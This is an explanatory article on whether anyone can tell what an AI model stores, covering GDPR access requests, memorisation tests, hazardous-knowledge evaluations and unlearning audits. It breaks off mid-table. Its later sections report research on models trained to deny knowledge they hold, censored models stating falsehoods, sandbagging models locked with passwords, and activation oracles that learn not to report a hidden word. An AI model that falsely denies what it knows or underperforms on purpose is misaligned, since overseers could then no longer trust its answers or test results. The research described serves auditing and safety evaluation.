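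*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* reports that the London court relied on technical experts. Stable Diffusion outputs pictures, so the court had no statements from the model about its own contents to consider. In the American case against Meta, the evidence about the models' contents consisted of an expert's attempts to extract text from them.

None of these courts had to decide how much a chatbot's denial should count as evidence, so the rulings don't establish that judges would ignore one. But a denial would have been a poor defence in Munich, because the outputs included the lyrics. An admission would have added little to that evidence, since it could have come from the chatbot's instructions.

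Rights holders who want to bring such a case usually don't have access to the model's weights. GEMA complained that everything relevant happened inside OpenAI's systems, to which users had no direct access. A claimant can still ask the model for the work by title, with web search off, and save the replies. According to the Munich judgment, OpenAI's API can also return the probabilities behind an output. A publisher could use these to check whether the model gave each word a high probability or produced a few of them by chance.

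## Access requests: asking what a model holds about a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to know what data a company processes about them. If Ana asks a chatbot whether it has information about her and it replies, "No, I don't have that information," she can put the same question to its developer, which has the weights and perhaps the training data. But the developer has no index of the weights either, and the main proposals for answering her involve prompting the model and passing on its output.

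### What Ana can demand

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process this information, must answer Ana's requests.

Under Article 15, Ana can ask whether the controller processes data about her, receive a copy, and learn where the data came from, as far as the controller knows. Article 16 lets her have wrong data corrected. Article 17 lets her have data erased in certain cases, such as when the controller had no legal ground for using it. The controller normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

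A shop can handle such a request by searching its customer database for Ana's name, but a model developer can't search the weights this way, so it is likely to rely on Article 11. Under that article, a controller that doesn't need to know whose data it holds doesn't have to keep extra information just to answer requests. If the developer can show that it can't identify Ana, it must tell her so where possible. Her rights apply again if she then supplies details that let it find her data.

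### Do weights hold personal data?

Ana can use these rights over the weights only if the weights contain personal data, and European authorities disagree about whether they do. In 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority took the position that weights never contain personal data. Its discussion paper, which the unrelated *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) reproduces as sample text, concludes that storing a language model does not by itself count as processing under the GDPR, and that nobody can demand access to the model itself. People can still make claims about a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and developers must follow the GDPR when they train on personal data.

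Hamburg's data protection authority argues that training turns personal data into abstract probability weights, which only capture how tokens relate to each other. The Danish authority has likewise compared models to statistical reports, which aren't personal data if they contain only aggregate results.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reject both arguments. They point out that the GDPR, like copyright law in the Munich ruling, applies regardless of the data's format. Unlike a statistical report, a model can produce information about a person when given that person's name. The information also doesn't have to be accurate to count as personal data.

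They also edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to change the surname it gave for the US president from Trump to Macron. The edit worked for the wording they had targeted, which suggests that the weights had held the association. But when they asked in a different way, the model still answered "Trump".

A president's name is extremely well known, so this experiment is no evidence about Ana's number. But Luo and colleagues got models to complete a small share of the phone numbers in their training data, and the less guessable ones very likely came from the weights. Hamburg's general "no" therefore looks wrong as a technical claim, although most people's details may well be absent from most models.

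The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a case-by-case test in Opinion 28/2024 for whether a model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. France's authority, CNIL, summarises the test in its guide for developers, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A model designed to produce information about people in its training data contains personal data. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that anyone could identify those people from the weights or extract their data through prompts.

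This test suits the evidence better than a general yes or no, because models differ so much in what they retain. But a developer that wants to call its model anonymous has to support a claim close to saying that the model contains no personal data. CNIL acknowledges that a quick test with specific prompts can show that a model has memorised data but can't rule out memorisation, and that a model that resists one kind of attack may not resist another.

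### How CNIL wants developers to answer

CNIL's view is that large language models trained on public sources generally do contain personal data, especially about public figures. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), published on 5 January, sets out how a developer should respond to someone like Ana. In outline:

1. The developer tells Ana whether it understands her request to be about the training data or the model.
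2. If it still has the training data, it can look for her there before testing the model.
3. If it can't identify her in the model, it tells her so and explains what further information would help. She can supply personal details, or prompts that she thinks bring out her data, such as the beginning of an article about her.
4. The developer queries the model, for example with a list of carefully chosen prompts based on what she supplied. It has to keep the model's own output apart from anything that a web search or a connected database adds.
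5. If it verifies that the model has memorised her data, it confirms this. If she asked for a copy, it sends her the results, including examples of outputs that contain her data.
6. If it can neither verify nor rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends telling her that it is "not impossible" that the model has memorised data about her. A developer that still has the training data should also confirm that it used her data for training and that the model may have stored them.

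Under the procedure, the developer tries to make the model produce the person's data, rather than asking the model whether it holds any and forwarding the reply. CNIL warns that even an output that matches the person's data may come from correlations learned from other data.

"Not impossible" is honest, but it is true of almost anyone whose details were ever online, so Ana learns little from it. If the prompts had a 20% chance of finding a stored number, finding nothing would lower the probability that hers is stored from 50% to about 44%. The developer could estimate that chance by running the same prompts for phone numbers known to be in the weights, and include the estimate in the reply.

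The best prompt Ana could supply would be the line from the tennis club's page, but she may not know that the page exists. The developer might know, if it kept records of its sources. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), an earlier version of the guidance, required developers that collected data from the web to keep the addresses of the pages they used. The 2026 version presents this as one option and states that the GDPR doesn't require it. The change saves developers work, but it may remove the most practical way of finding the best prompt.

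### Letting the model answer

The Swiss law firm VISCHER had proposed something similar in *The right of access to large language models* (2024). The firm argues that a controller uses the personal data in a model only by prompting it, so the controller should answer access requests by prompting the model too. In the firm's view, the law doesn't require the controller to analyse the weights by other means.

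The controller also only needs to consider prompts it can reasonably be expected to use. A company that uses a model only to translate documents could therefore tell Ana that the model contains no personal data for its purposes, while OpenAI might have to give a different answer about the same model. The company's answer can be legally correct without telling Ana what the weights contain. VISCHER expects that "negative responses will therefore be the absolute rule".

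For controllers that do need to investigate, the firm describes four options. They can run standard prompts, such as "500 words about [name]". They can search their records of past prompts and outputs for the person's data. They can let the person write the prompts. Or they can describe the training data instead of testing the model. This is roughly how the options compare on four common problems:

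| What the person receives | Stored data it can miss | Invented facts | Namesakes | Web search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs from standard prompts | Anything the name alone doesn't cue | Likely | Likely | None if search is off |
| Past outputs from the controller's records | Anything no user has yet brought out | Likely | Likely | Included unless the records mark them |
| Outputs from the person's own prompts | Anything the person can't cue | Likely | Less likely with good details | None if search is off |
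| Information about the training data | Doesn't show what the weights kept | None from the model | Likely | None |

**Missed data.** A standard prompt would probably miss the number from the tennis club's page. Past outputs might include it if someone had asked the chatbot how to book a court, but the controller would have to search its records for the digits as well as the name. A search for Fernando's name would miss every conversation in which a chatbot had presented his number as an online pharmacy's. Ana's own prompts can draw on old addresses, jobs and clubs that a controller wouldn't know about. Searching the training data could find the club's page even if no prompt produced the number.

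VISCHER suggests identifying invented facts by asking the same question in different ways and at different temperatures, since invented details tend to change between answers. The firm tried this with the birthday of the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. GPT-4o gave various dates for "Max Schrems", but gave 11 October 1987 for "Maximilian Schrems" in 20 of 21 answers. The form of the name evidently affected the answer, so a controller should test every form the person uses.

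Consistency is a useful clue that a model has stored a fact, but a consistency check can accept false answers and reject true ones. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, asked eight models, including GPT-5, about 100 people who don't exist. Most of the models confidently gave default answers, such as "+1" for a phone number or "ambidextrous" for handedness. A consistency check could accept these as stored facts. It could also reject a real phone number that the model stores weakly and produces only occasionally, and the controller would then omit the one correct answer from its reply. Running the same prompts with invented names would catch many of the defaults, but it wouldn't stop the check from rejecting correct answers that the model rarely gives.

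VISCHER also advises against asking the model how confident it is, because models tend to overstate their confidence. Some newer models report their confidence much more accurately on trivia, but nobody seems to have shown that they also do so for private details.

**Namesakes.** David Rosenthal, the lawyer who wrote VISCHER's article, asked GPT-4o about himself and got a description of an American film director. Adding "Zurich", "lawyer" or "data protection" didn't help, and Zurich has another lawyer with the same name anyway. A controller that sends Ana everything the model produces under her name may be disclosing someone else's data. Extra details can help the model pick out the right person, but as Staufer and colleagues point out, they can also steer it towards stereotypes. If the prompt mentions that Ana is from Seville, the model may answer with what is typical of people from Seville.

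A controller can exclude web search results by running the model directly. VISCHER suggests that a company using a well-known model could invite Ana to try ChatGPT herself as a first step, but she usually can't be sure that she has excluded web results.

The most informative procedure would combine the options. The developer would search the training data for Ana's number, prompt the model with the text before it, and compare the result with similar numbers the model can't have seen. This would avoid most of the problems above, but only for data Ana has told the developer to look for, and only if the developer kept the training data in searchable form. Nolte and colleagues add that the developer should make clear in any such reply that nobody can extract all the personal data in a model.

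### Ranking a true fact among false ones

A model can store a fact too weakly to produce it in an ordinary answer. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes the WikiMem test, which can detect some of these facts because it uses probabilities instead of generated text. The test inserts a person's name and a fact into a sentence, such as "Ana's occupation is dentist", and measures how unlikely the sentence is according to the model. The measure is the loss used in membership inference, summed over the tokens instead of averaged. The test does the same with 100 false alternatives, such as "nurse" and "carpenter", and counts the true fact as memorised if its sentence is the most likely.

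Common occupations would have an unfair advantage if the test ranked the sentences by surprise alone. Staufer therefore also measures each sentence with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". At the settings used in the study, the score simplifies to

score = average surprise with similar names − surprise with the real name

(The full formula also compares the person with a generic "this person", but that term cancels out at these settings.)

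Suppose Ana is a dentist, and the test gives these invented figures for three of the occupations:

| Occupation | Surprise with Ana's name | Average with similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 6.5 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Nurse | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Carpenter | 8.3 | 8.2 | −0.1 |

(The figures leave out the words before the occupation, which don't affect the ranking.)

The model gives "nurse" the highest probability, so it would be more likely to call Ana a nurse than a dentist. But "nurse" is almost as likely for people with similar names. "Dentist" is the only occupation that Ana's own name makes much more likely, so "dentist" ranks first. The weights seem to link Ana with dentistry, even though the model would usually give the wrong answer if someone asked what she does.

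Staufer tested 15 models, with 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on facts about 200 people from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia. Half of the people had a strong web presence and half a weak one. The facts were their occupation, languages, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship, each tested in 11 wordings. By a strict count, which required the true fact to rank first in every wording, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known ones. A lenient count, which required the true fact to rank first in only one wording, gave over 80% for the well-known group.

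By chance, a single true fact would rank first among 101 candidates about 1% of the time, and at least once in 11 independent attempts about 10% of the time. Chance therefore inflates the lenient figure somewhat but can't explain most of it. Staufer suggests that the lenient figure may be the more relevant one in law, because data count as accessible if someone could reasonably be expected to retrieve them. Even if only one wording makes the model reveal a fact, a person could happen to use that wording.

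The amount memorised varied between models and didn't simply grow with size. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had memorised nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, while Llama 3.1 8B had memorised nothing about only three. Adding true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the scores in every model, perhaps because it made more continuations plausible. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so the results may overstate what these models hold about someone like Ana.

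### Why the test needs the facts in advance

WikiMem can rank "dentist" first only if the tester includes it in the list. If the list contained only "nurse" and "carpenter", "nurse" would rank first, and a tester who didn't know Ana's occupation might mistake it for a stored fact. The test can therefore check for a known item that the tester supplies, but it can't list everything the model holds about her.

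A phone number makes this harder still. Someone who didn't know the seven unpredictable digits of Ana's number would have to score ten million candidates, and some of the false ones would probably get high scores by chance. If Ana supplies the number, the developer needs to compare it with only a hundred or so others. But she would have to give the developer the data she is worried about, although CNIL says the developer may use it only to handle her request.

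The test also requires the probability of a sentence chosen by the tester, which most commercial chatbots don't provide. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built a version for such models in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*. A user enters a true fact, and the tool mixes its first two characters with 20 random two-character beginnings. It then prompts the model to complete sentences that end in these fragments and reports the model's top answer overall.

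With this tool, 303 residents of EU countries tested GPT-4o on themselves, choosing which facts to check. These are some of the results:

| Fact | People who tested it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94.4% |
| Native language | 56 | 76.8% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72.2% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38.5% |
| Occupation | 30 | 6.7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4.4% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

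GPT-4o did best on facts it could guess from a name or choose from a few options. Accuracy was 50.3% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% among those who didn't. Staufer and Morehouse argue that the model wasn't just guessing the most common answer, because it was often right about less common eye and hair colours. But their tool gave the model the first two letters of the right answer. "Bl" is a strong hint that someone's eyes are blue, which could explain this result without any stored knowledge.

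The two correct dates of birth are harder to explain as guesses and may reflect dates in the training data, though the participants themselves judged whether an answer was correct. Four people are far too few to show that GPT-4o doesn't store phone numbers. In an earlier survey, phone numbers were among the facts people worried about most, but hardly anyone chose to test theirs.

Staufer and colleagues caution that a correct answer doesn't reveal whether the model memorised a record, inferred the fact from other clues or guessed from what is common. Even a correct guess could harm Ana if the chatbot tells other people.

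### Complaints against OpenAI

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, took these questions to regulators by filing a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had got wrong. According to VISCHER, which thinks the complainant may have been Schrems, the complaint also objects that OpenAI refused to provide information about what its models contain.

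The case shows that Article 16 can be hard to apply to a model. If ChatGPT gives a different wrong date each time, the weights may contain no date for OpenAI to correct. But the wrong answer still concerns a real person, and CNIL said in its 2024 guidance that such outputs can be personal data whether or not they are accurate. A complaint about the output can therefore succeed even if nobody establishes what the weights hold.

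noyb filed another complaint in Norway in March 2025, after ChatGPT had falsely described a man as the murderer of two of his children. The story included some true details about his life. ChatGPT had since gained web search and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. Nolte and colleagues listed noyb's case against OpenAI as pending in 2025, and no final decision on either complaint seems to have been published.

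### Blocked names

OpenAI has also used the cruder remedy of stopping ChatGPT from writing certain names. In late 2024, users noticed that its replies broke off with an error message when it was about to write one of them. One was "David Mayer", which OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake. Another belonged to an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had falsely said went to prison for bribery. The names reportedly still appeared in replies from OpenAI's developer interface, which is consistent with an output filter blocking them while the weights stayed the same.

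Such a filter can protect someone from a harmful falsehood, but the error message does not reveal what the weights contain about that person. The filter also affects everyone else with the same name.

CNIL accepts filters as a substitute when retraining would be disproportionate, if they are effective and users can't get around them, but filters don't delete data from the model. CNIL prefers filters that detect personal data in general to lists of blocked names, partly because a list can reveal who is on it, as happened when users began to search for names that ChatGPT couldn't write.

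Retraining the model without a person's data is more effective, but CNIL doesn't expect developers to do it for everyone. If a public figure asks for erasure from a model that correctly describes their public role, the cost of retraining may justify a refusal. The case for action is stronger if a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim. Where a developer does retrain, it can handle many requests at once and use filters in the meantime. (Whether it can then prove that the data are gone is a question for audits of unlearning.)

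### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the original proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could identify them. The proposal would also let controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data, and make it easier for developers to justify training on personal data.

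Member states were still negotiating in September 2026, when Ireland held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. noyb, which is campaigning against the changes, says in *AI* that a leaked Irish proposal puts AI companies' profits ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights.

If the narrower definition became law, a company that runs a downloaded model could more easily argue, much as VISCHER already does, that the weights are not personal data in its hands. It could then refuse Ana's request without prompting the model, even if the model would complete the tennis club's line with her number.

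## Dangerous knowledge: telling ignorance from refusal and denial

A developer can prompt a model with the tennis club's line and compare the output with Ana's real number. This check is harder to run on knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, because developers train models to withhold it. A model trained this way may give the same reply whether or not its weights contain the material. Printing the material in full would settle the matter, as it would for a novel or a phone number, but no one wants the model to do that.

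### What a "no" can mean

As a harmless example, suppose the gate at Ana's club has a code, and someone asks a chatbot whether it knows the code.

| | What the weights hold | Reply | Is the reply true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nothing about the code | "I don't know it." | Yes |
| Refusal | The code, or nothing | "I can't help with that." | It makes no claim about the weights |
| False denial | The code | "I don't know it." | No |
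| Uncombined parts | Facts from which the code follows | "I don't know it." | Only until the model works it out |

In the last case, one web page might say that the code is the club's founding year backwards, and another that the club opened in 1987. A search of the training data for "7891" would find nothing, and the model may never have produced the code, but it could probably work it out if asked. This case matters a great deal for dangerous subjects, because many of the separate facts have ordinary scientific uses and the danger comes from putting them together.

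### Models trained to keep a harmless secret

Experimenters can study false denial safely by giving a model a harmless secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. Some play a guessing game, giving hints about a word such as "gold" without saying it. Others answer personal questions as if the user were a woman, or in another version a man, but say they have no information about the user's gender. A third group follows a coded instruction without revealing it, although that secret is in the prompt, not the weights.

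The models inferred the secret word and the user's gender from training examples that stated neither. Weights can therefore hold information that is only implicit in the training text.

The researchers then used a smaller language model as an auditor. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus any information an investigation method had added, and had to guess the secret. It got one guess at the word or the gender (for gender, chance is 50%) and five at the coded instruction. When the secret-keeping model refused a direct question, the reply itself gave the auditor no clue to the secret.

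The best text-only methods raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the gender and the coded instruction. Almost nothing worked for the secret word. Reading activations also helped with the gender and the instruction, but less. One of these methods, the logit lens, translates the activations at a middle layer into the words they make most likely at that point. The same readings from a model without the secret gave the auditor little or no help, so the useful signal came from training the model on the secret.

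Cywiński and colleagues explain that the readings were of limited use because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of it. They had got much better results in an earlier draft, before they mixed unrelated chat data into the training of the word and gender models, but the narrower training had biased the activations towards the secret and made it unrealistically easy to read.

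Such a denial doesn't by itself show whether a model has information about the user's gender, because an ordinary chatbot without that information would correctly give the same answer. Researchers trained these models to deny having it, so the models are not evidence of how often commercial chatbots deny having information that they do have.

### Better readings, and what they miss

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. On the same secret-keeping models, this oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle often guessed wrong because nobody had trained it to express uncertainty.

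Another of their tests deals more directly with stored facts. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. They then used the oracle to read a model's activations while it processed only "My name is" followed by one of the names. The oracle got about 14% of the attributes right for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Yet the trained models correctly answered open-ended questions about the same people more than 80% of the time. When a model will answer, asking for a fact can work much better than looking for it in the activations.

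An activation oracle's success seems to depend a lot on what the model is doing when it is read. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained Qwen3-8B models to hide a word. While a model was giving a hint, which it can hardly do without drawing on the word, an oracle recovered the exact word 93% of the time. Models that had learned to refuse outright were harder to read.

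They also found that training an oracle on the activations of a model that hides a word, such as "moon", made the oracle worse at finding that word. For one group of models, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the word 94% of the time, oracles trained on models hiding other words did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word did so 35% of the time. Simple probes could still find the word inside these last oracles, which had apparently learned not to report it. An oracle that reports nothing hidden may therefore have the same problem as the model it is supposed to check.

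### Denials that developers trained into real models

Some released models withhold facts that no experimenter planted in them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open models that Chinese developers train to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods, but occasionally answer truthfully.

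The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could include. Over ten answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking supplied 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it supplied 73%. Those examples contained none of the missing facts, so the weights must already have held them. The researchers chose the questions because they often drew false answers, so the gap is weak evidence of how much a typical model conceals.

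They also tested self-report by asking the models whether their last answer had contained anything inaccurate. Qwen3-32B's confessions were informative, though it confessed too often. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. When the researchers presented the same answers as another model's work, the censored models judged them nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects. So a model can have the knowledge to recognise a falsehood and still give a useless answer when asked about its own answers.

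### How developers test for hazardous knowledge

Developers publish their safety tests in reports called system cards. *System card*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, lists knowledge questions, long written tasks, experts' attempts to get harmful help from the model, and trials in which people use the model to attempt a task. Developers still used these kinds of tests in 2026.

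Multiple-choice tests take the least effort to run, but their results are the easiest to misread. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) examined a widely used set of four-option biology questions. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model could do fairly well on such a test with very little biology in its weights.

Harder tests compare models with specialists. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 0.574 on a virology test that includes images, against an expert baseline of 0.221. The notes also describe a trial in which the control group averaged 0.27 and people who used Mythos Preview as an agent averaged 0.68.

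A human trial can detect when a model's weights contain the separate facts but not their combination, because participants have to put the facts together and the model can help them do it. Since participants' improvement may come from the model's reasoning or tools as well as from stored facts, trials are a good measure of danger but a rather poor measure of what the weights contain.

Testers measure refusal separately from knowledge. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones correctly. Neither figure measures how many of the refused prompts it could have answered.

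The final decision is a matter of judgement. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known chemical or biological weapons but fell short of the company's threshold for novel ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. According to MCNAIR's review of the assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic now asks whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

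In all these accounts, the tests of hazardous knowledge score an answer, a piece of work or a person's performance, not the model's own statement about what it knows.

### When a low score hides knowledge

Avoiding self-report does not remove the problem of concealment, because a model can also hide knowledge by giving wrong answers. On a test with four options, if a model guesses whenever it doesn't know an answer or conceals it,

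score = 0.25 + 0.75 × (share of answers that the model knows and gives)

A model that knows 40% of the answers and gives them all scores 0.55. So does a model that knows 80% and guesses on half of those. (A score well below 0.25 would be suspicious in itself, since a model can hardly avoid the right answers that consistently without knowing them.)

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tried to detect such concealment without knowing what was being hidden. They made models hide what they knew about subjects such as athletes or wars, then trained a classifier to identify these models from short stories on other subjects. They avoided dangerous subjects because safety training already changes how models respond to them, which would have made the results hard to interpret.

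The classifier was right more than 95% of the time for small models trained to conceal knowledge. For small models only instructed to conceal it, the classifier reached at most 73%, and for larger ones, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-5, it did no better than chance. Ten graduate students who judged outputs from a small model were right 64% of the time for the instructed version and 70% for the trained one. But a tester with the weights can easily run the model without the instruction.

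Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder contest involving the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did their best but had been given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team had 160 hours of work to find the sandbaggers and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled the other three models as sandbaggers.

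The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They identified the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the relevant one either way. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which sandbag for reasons of their own might be harder to restore to full performance than ones locked with a password.

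Taylor and colleagues suggest that training a model to stop refusing might accidentally teach it to conceal what it knows by giving poor answers instead. The publication Transformer reports that, in the system card for its recent model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says "we would likely be unable to catch it" if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Transformer also quotes an OpenAI researcher who is "very worried" that Astra already does this on some safety work, though a worry is much weaker evidence than a test result.

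### Models that never saw the material

The best evidence that a model is ignorant of something comes from controlling its training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from a training set and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on the unfiltered data.

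The researchers scored each possible answer separately by its probability, to keep the models from using clues in the options. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this test. On subjects outside biology, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

A low score could still have meant suppressed knowledge, so the researchers trained the models further and watched whether the knowledge came back. The most revealing comparison used ordinary Wikipedia text. Some models had read the biology and then received extra training to suppress it, and their scores rose quickly once they trained on the Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores did not change. The text evidently didn't teach the biology, so the suppressed models must have held it all along. (For removal after training in general, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, found no method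 that achieves true forgetting.)

The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

Here the evidence that the knowledge is absent consists of a record of what the developer removed, a test score near chance and the difficulty of putting the knowledge back. None of it depends on the model's statements about itself. It is still not proof, because a filter can miss documents and about a thousand questions cover only part of one field. The models are also small, and a larger one might infer more from the documents that remain.

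The filtered and unfiltered models would suit the near-twin test of self-report, since they differ mainly in their training data. But O'Brien and colleagues gave them no chat training and did not run such a test.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A chatbot with web search could fetch such a document itself.

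## Audits of unlearning: can anyone verify that content is gone?

Filtering works only before training. If Ana asks for erasure after the model has been trained, the developer has to retrain it or change its existing weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data, called the forget set. The remaining training data are called the retain set. If the developer then tells Ana that her number is gone, she will want to know how anyone checked.

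### The standard: a model retrained without the data

Training involves random choices, so retraining twice on the same data gives two different models. The formal standard therefore compares the probability distributions over the models that unlearning and retraining could produce. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines unlearning as exact if its distribution is the same as that of retraining on the retain set alone. The obvious way to achieve this is to retrain, but it takes less compute to split the data into parts from the start, train a separate model on each part and combine their answers. An erasure request then requires retraining only the model whose part contained the erased data.

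Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights directly and tolerates some difference from retraining. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use the common definition. If U is the unlearned model and R is one produced from the retain set alone, then for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ

Pr[R in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in S] + δ

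Under this guarantee, any property one could check about a model must be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining without the data. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a property that 10% of retrained models have can appear in at most about 11% of unlearned ones. With ε = 5, a property that 0.5% of retrained models have could appear in 74% of unlearned ones, so the guarantee would be of little use.

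Some methods have a proof that they meet a stated ε and δ. Most of these proofs assume that the loss is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, and only a handful of recent methods have proofs that cover it. Other methods are heuristics, such as training the model to give the forget set a lower probability.

The retrained reference rarely exists for a large language model. *Unlearning Imperative*, a survey by Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025), estimates that retraining costs millions of dollars and takes weeks of work. A developer that had retrained its model would release that version and have no need for the unlearned one. Researchers get around this by fine-tuning small models on a known set of texts, because they can repeat the fine-tuning with some of the texts left out using little compute.

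Even retraining without the club's page may leave Ana's number in the weights if the number also appears on a tournament page that nobody listed. Near-duplicates often had this effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment. *Confess What You Know* (2026) attributes many unlearning failures to a mismatch between the forget set and what the model has memorised. It proposes building the forget set to match the model's memory, without using the original data. So far the method covers only facts that fit a simple subject-relation-object pattern.

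### An audit that can refute but not confirm

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested whether unlearning methods achieve a small ε. They repeatedly trained a model, choosing at random which candidate batches to include in its data, and then unlearned part of that data. An auditor guessed from the resulting model which batches had been included. If the unlearning was good, the guesses should have been close to chance. Guesses that were reliably better than chance gave a lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence.

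ε had to exceed 81.5 for a small image classifier that the researchers had only trained further on the retain set. The worst result was 142.5, for a method that estimates how the weights would have differed without the data. The proof for this method assumes a convex loss, which the classifier didn't have. On a tiny model trained on Shakespeare, lowering the probability of the forget set gave a lower bound on ε of only 0.17, so a method can look bad on one model and fine on another.

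Two methods whose proofs did apply gave very small bounds. For one of them, the bound stayed near zero even when the researchers set the permitted ε to 100,000, which is too large to give any meaningful guarantee. A low bound can mean that the unlearning worked or that the audit was too weak to detect that it hadn't. The audit also took dozens of rounds of training and unlearning for each method, which would take too much compute for a frontier model.

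### Why "I don't know" is weak evidence

Auditors of language models mostly use easier checks, and the easiest is to ask the model for the content. For example, an auditor might ask Ana's chatbot for her phone number, which it used to give, and get the reply "I don't know."

Some unlearning methods produce the reply "I don't know" directly. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes methods that train the model to refuse questions about the forget set, and others that train it to give a false answer. After training to refuse, "I don't know" shows that the model learned the reply, but it is very little evidence about whether the weights still contain the number.

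A model that had never seen the number might not even say "I don't know" so reliably, since models often invent details. Imagine that such a model would say it 80% of the time, and that a model which still holds the number but has learned to hide it would say it 99% of the time. An auditor who thought there was a 50% chance that the number was gone should then revise this to

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 45%

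With these invented figures, the reply is slight evidence that the number is still there. Real figures could point the other way, so an auditor would need to know both before drawing any conclusion. A stock refusal may also reveal something Ana would rather keep private. Tiwary and colleagues point out that such refusals can show outsiders that an item was once in the training data and that someone asked for its removal.

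### Scores, repeated answers and further training

An auditor can instead score the model's answers against the truth. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, compared this with more demanding checks. One of their tests used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on news articles and then made to unlearn some of them. The table gives some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score means that less of the forget set came out:

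| Model | Continuing the articles | Questions about them | 64 sampled answers | Continuing, after further training | Questions, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | – | – |
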